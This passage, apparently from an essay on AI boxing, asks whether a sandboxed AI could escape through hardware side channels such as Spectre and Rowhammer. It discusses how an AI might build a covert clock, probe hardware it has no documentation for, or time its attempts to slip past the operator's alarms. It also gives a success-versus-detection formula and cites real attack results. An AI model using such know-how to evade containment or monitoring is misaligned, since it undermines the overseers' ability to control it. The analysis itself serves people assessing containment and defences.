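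The most serious objection concerned Spectre, an inward leak that lets a program read data it shouldn't have access to. It remains a practical problem. TechRadar reports that a variant published in 2026 could extract a scrambled copy of the administrator's password from Linux at more than 5 kilobytes per second. The author replied that such attacks need a clock or a substitute for one, and that a deterministic sandbox would provide neither. The objector suspected that a program might build a crude clock from some other physical effect, perhaps by counting how many memory accesses it takes to flip a bit.

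Neither tested this. The author's argument is correct for a computer that runs the program exactly as written, so the dispute is about the word "correctly". An AI that can choose its memory accesses may be able to cause errors that would almost never occur by chance, and the error rates in the government study don't cover errors caused this way. Blockchain programs are some evidence for the author's argument, since thousands of different computers have to run them and get identical results, but they don't have the scale or hardware of a large AI model.

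The first condition does not hold at all for today's language models, because developers train them on human writing, including processor manuals and research on side channels. A deterministic sandbox could still make it harder for a model to learn about the particular machine it runs on, but it would do nothing about outputs. A person who reads the AI's text may act on it, so the AI can have considerable influence even through an interface that passes only the permitted text.

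### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different situations. An AI that can run any program for hours controls the timing of its memory accesses, the load on the processor and, to some extent, the radio waves the machine gives off, whereas an AI that can send only one of ten approved messages controls almost none of this. Yudkowsky's argument is far stronger in the first case, and the engineer's is stronger in the second. Commercial pressure favours the first, because an AI that can do more is usually more useful.

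The sides also disagree about how much the AI would know about its target. The engineer expects an attacker to struggle to learn the exact hardware, software and error-correcting code. Secrecy has slowed people down. To attack DDR5 memory, Marazzi and colleagues first had to work out defences that its manufacturer had kept secret, and then precisely track thousands of refreshes. But they succeeded, and AI agents have since worked out undocumented processor features by experiment. It is therefore safer to assume that secrecy would only delay an AI, unless the AI has no way to run experiments.

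Practising on a copy helps an attacker much less with memory chips than with a program, whose copies are identical. Fei found that attacks designed without measurements of the actual device were unreliable. The method in *ROBBIN* therefore measures the target's memory first, which means the attacker has to experiment on the real system, where somebody might notice.

That leaves the question of what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose each attempt works with probability p, and the operator notices each failure with probability d and shuts the AI out. If the AI keeps trying and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds before the operator notices is

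p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that an attempt works | Operator notices every failure | Operator notices 1 failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |

An alarm is very effective against an attacker who has to guess, but much less so against one who has practised on a copy of the system. If no attack exists, the AI will never succeed, however long it tries.

Real attacks vary widely in how visible their failures are. Hackaday notes that a failed attempt on the Linux network flaw only breaks off a connection, so the attacker can try again. GPUThor is much easier to notice. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that, with error correction on, a day of hammering one section of memory caused 11 errors that the card detected and one that it missed. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until somebody reset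 it. If the errors came in random order and the operator intervened at the first detected error, the missed one would come before it about 1 time in 12. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single missed error. To be useful to the attacker, that error would also have to land in the right place.

A careful attacker can sometimes avoid such failures, as the Amsterdam researchers did by timing their memory reads, but will still cause errors that the memory corrects automatically. GPUThor therefore advises operators to monitor the number of memory errors and to keep untrusted programs off their graphics cards.
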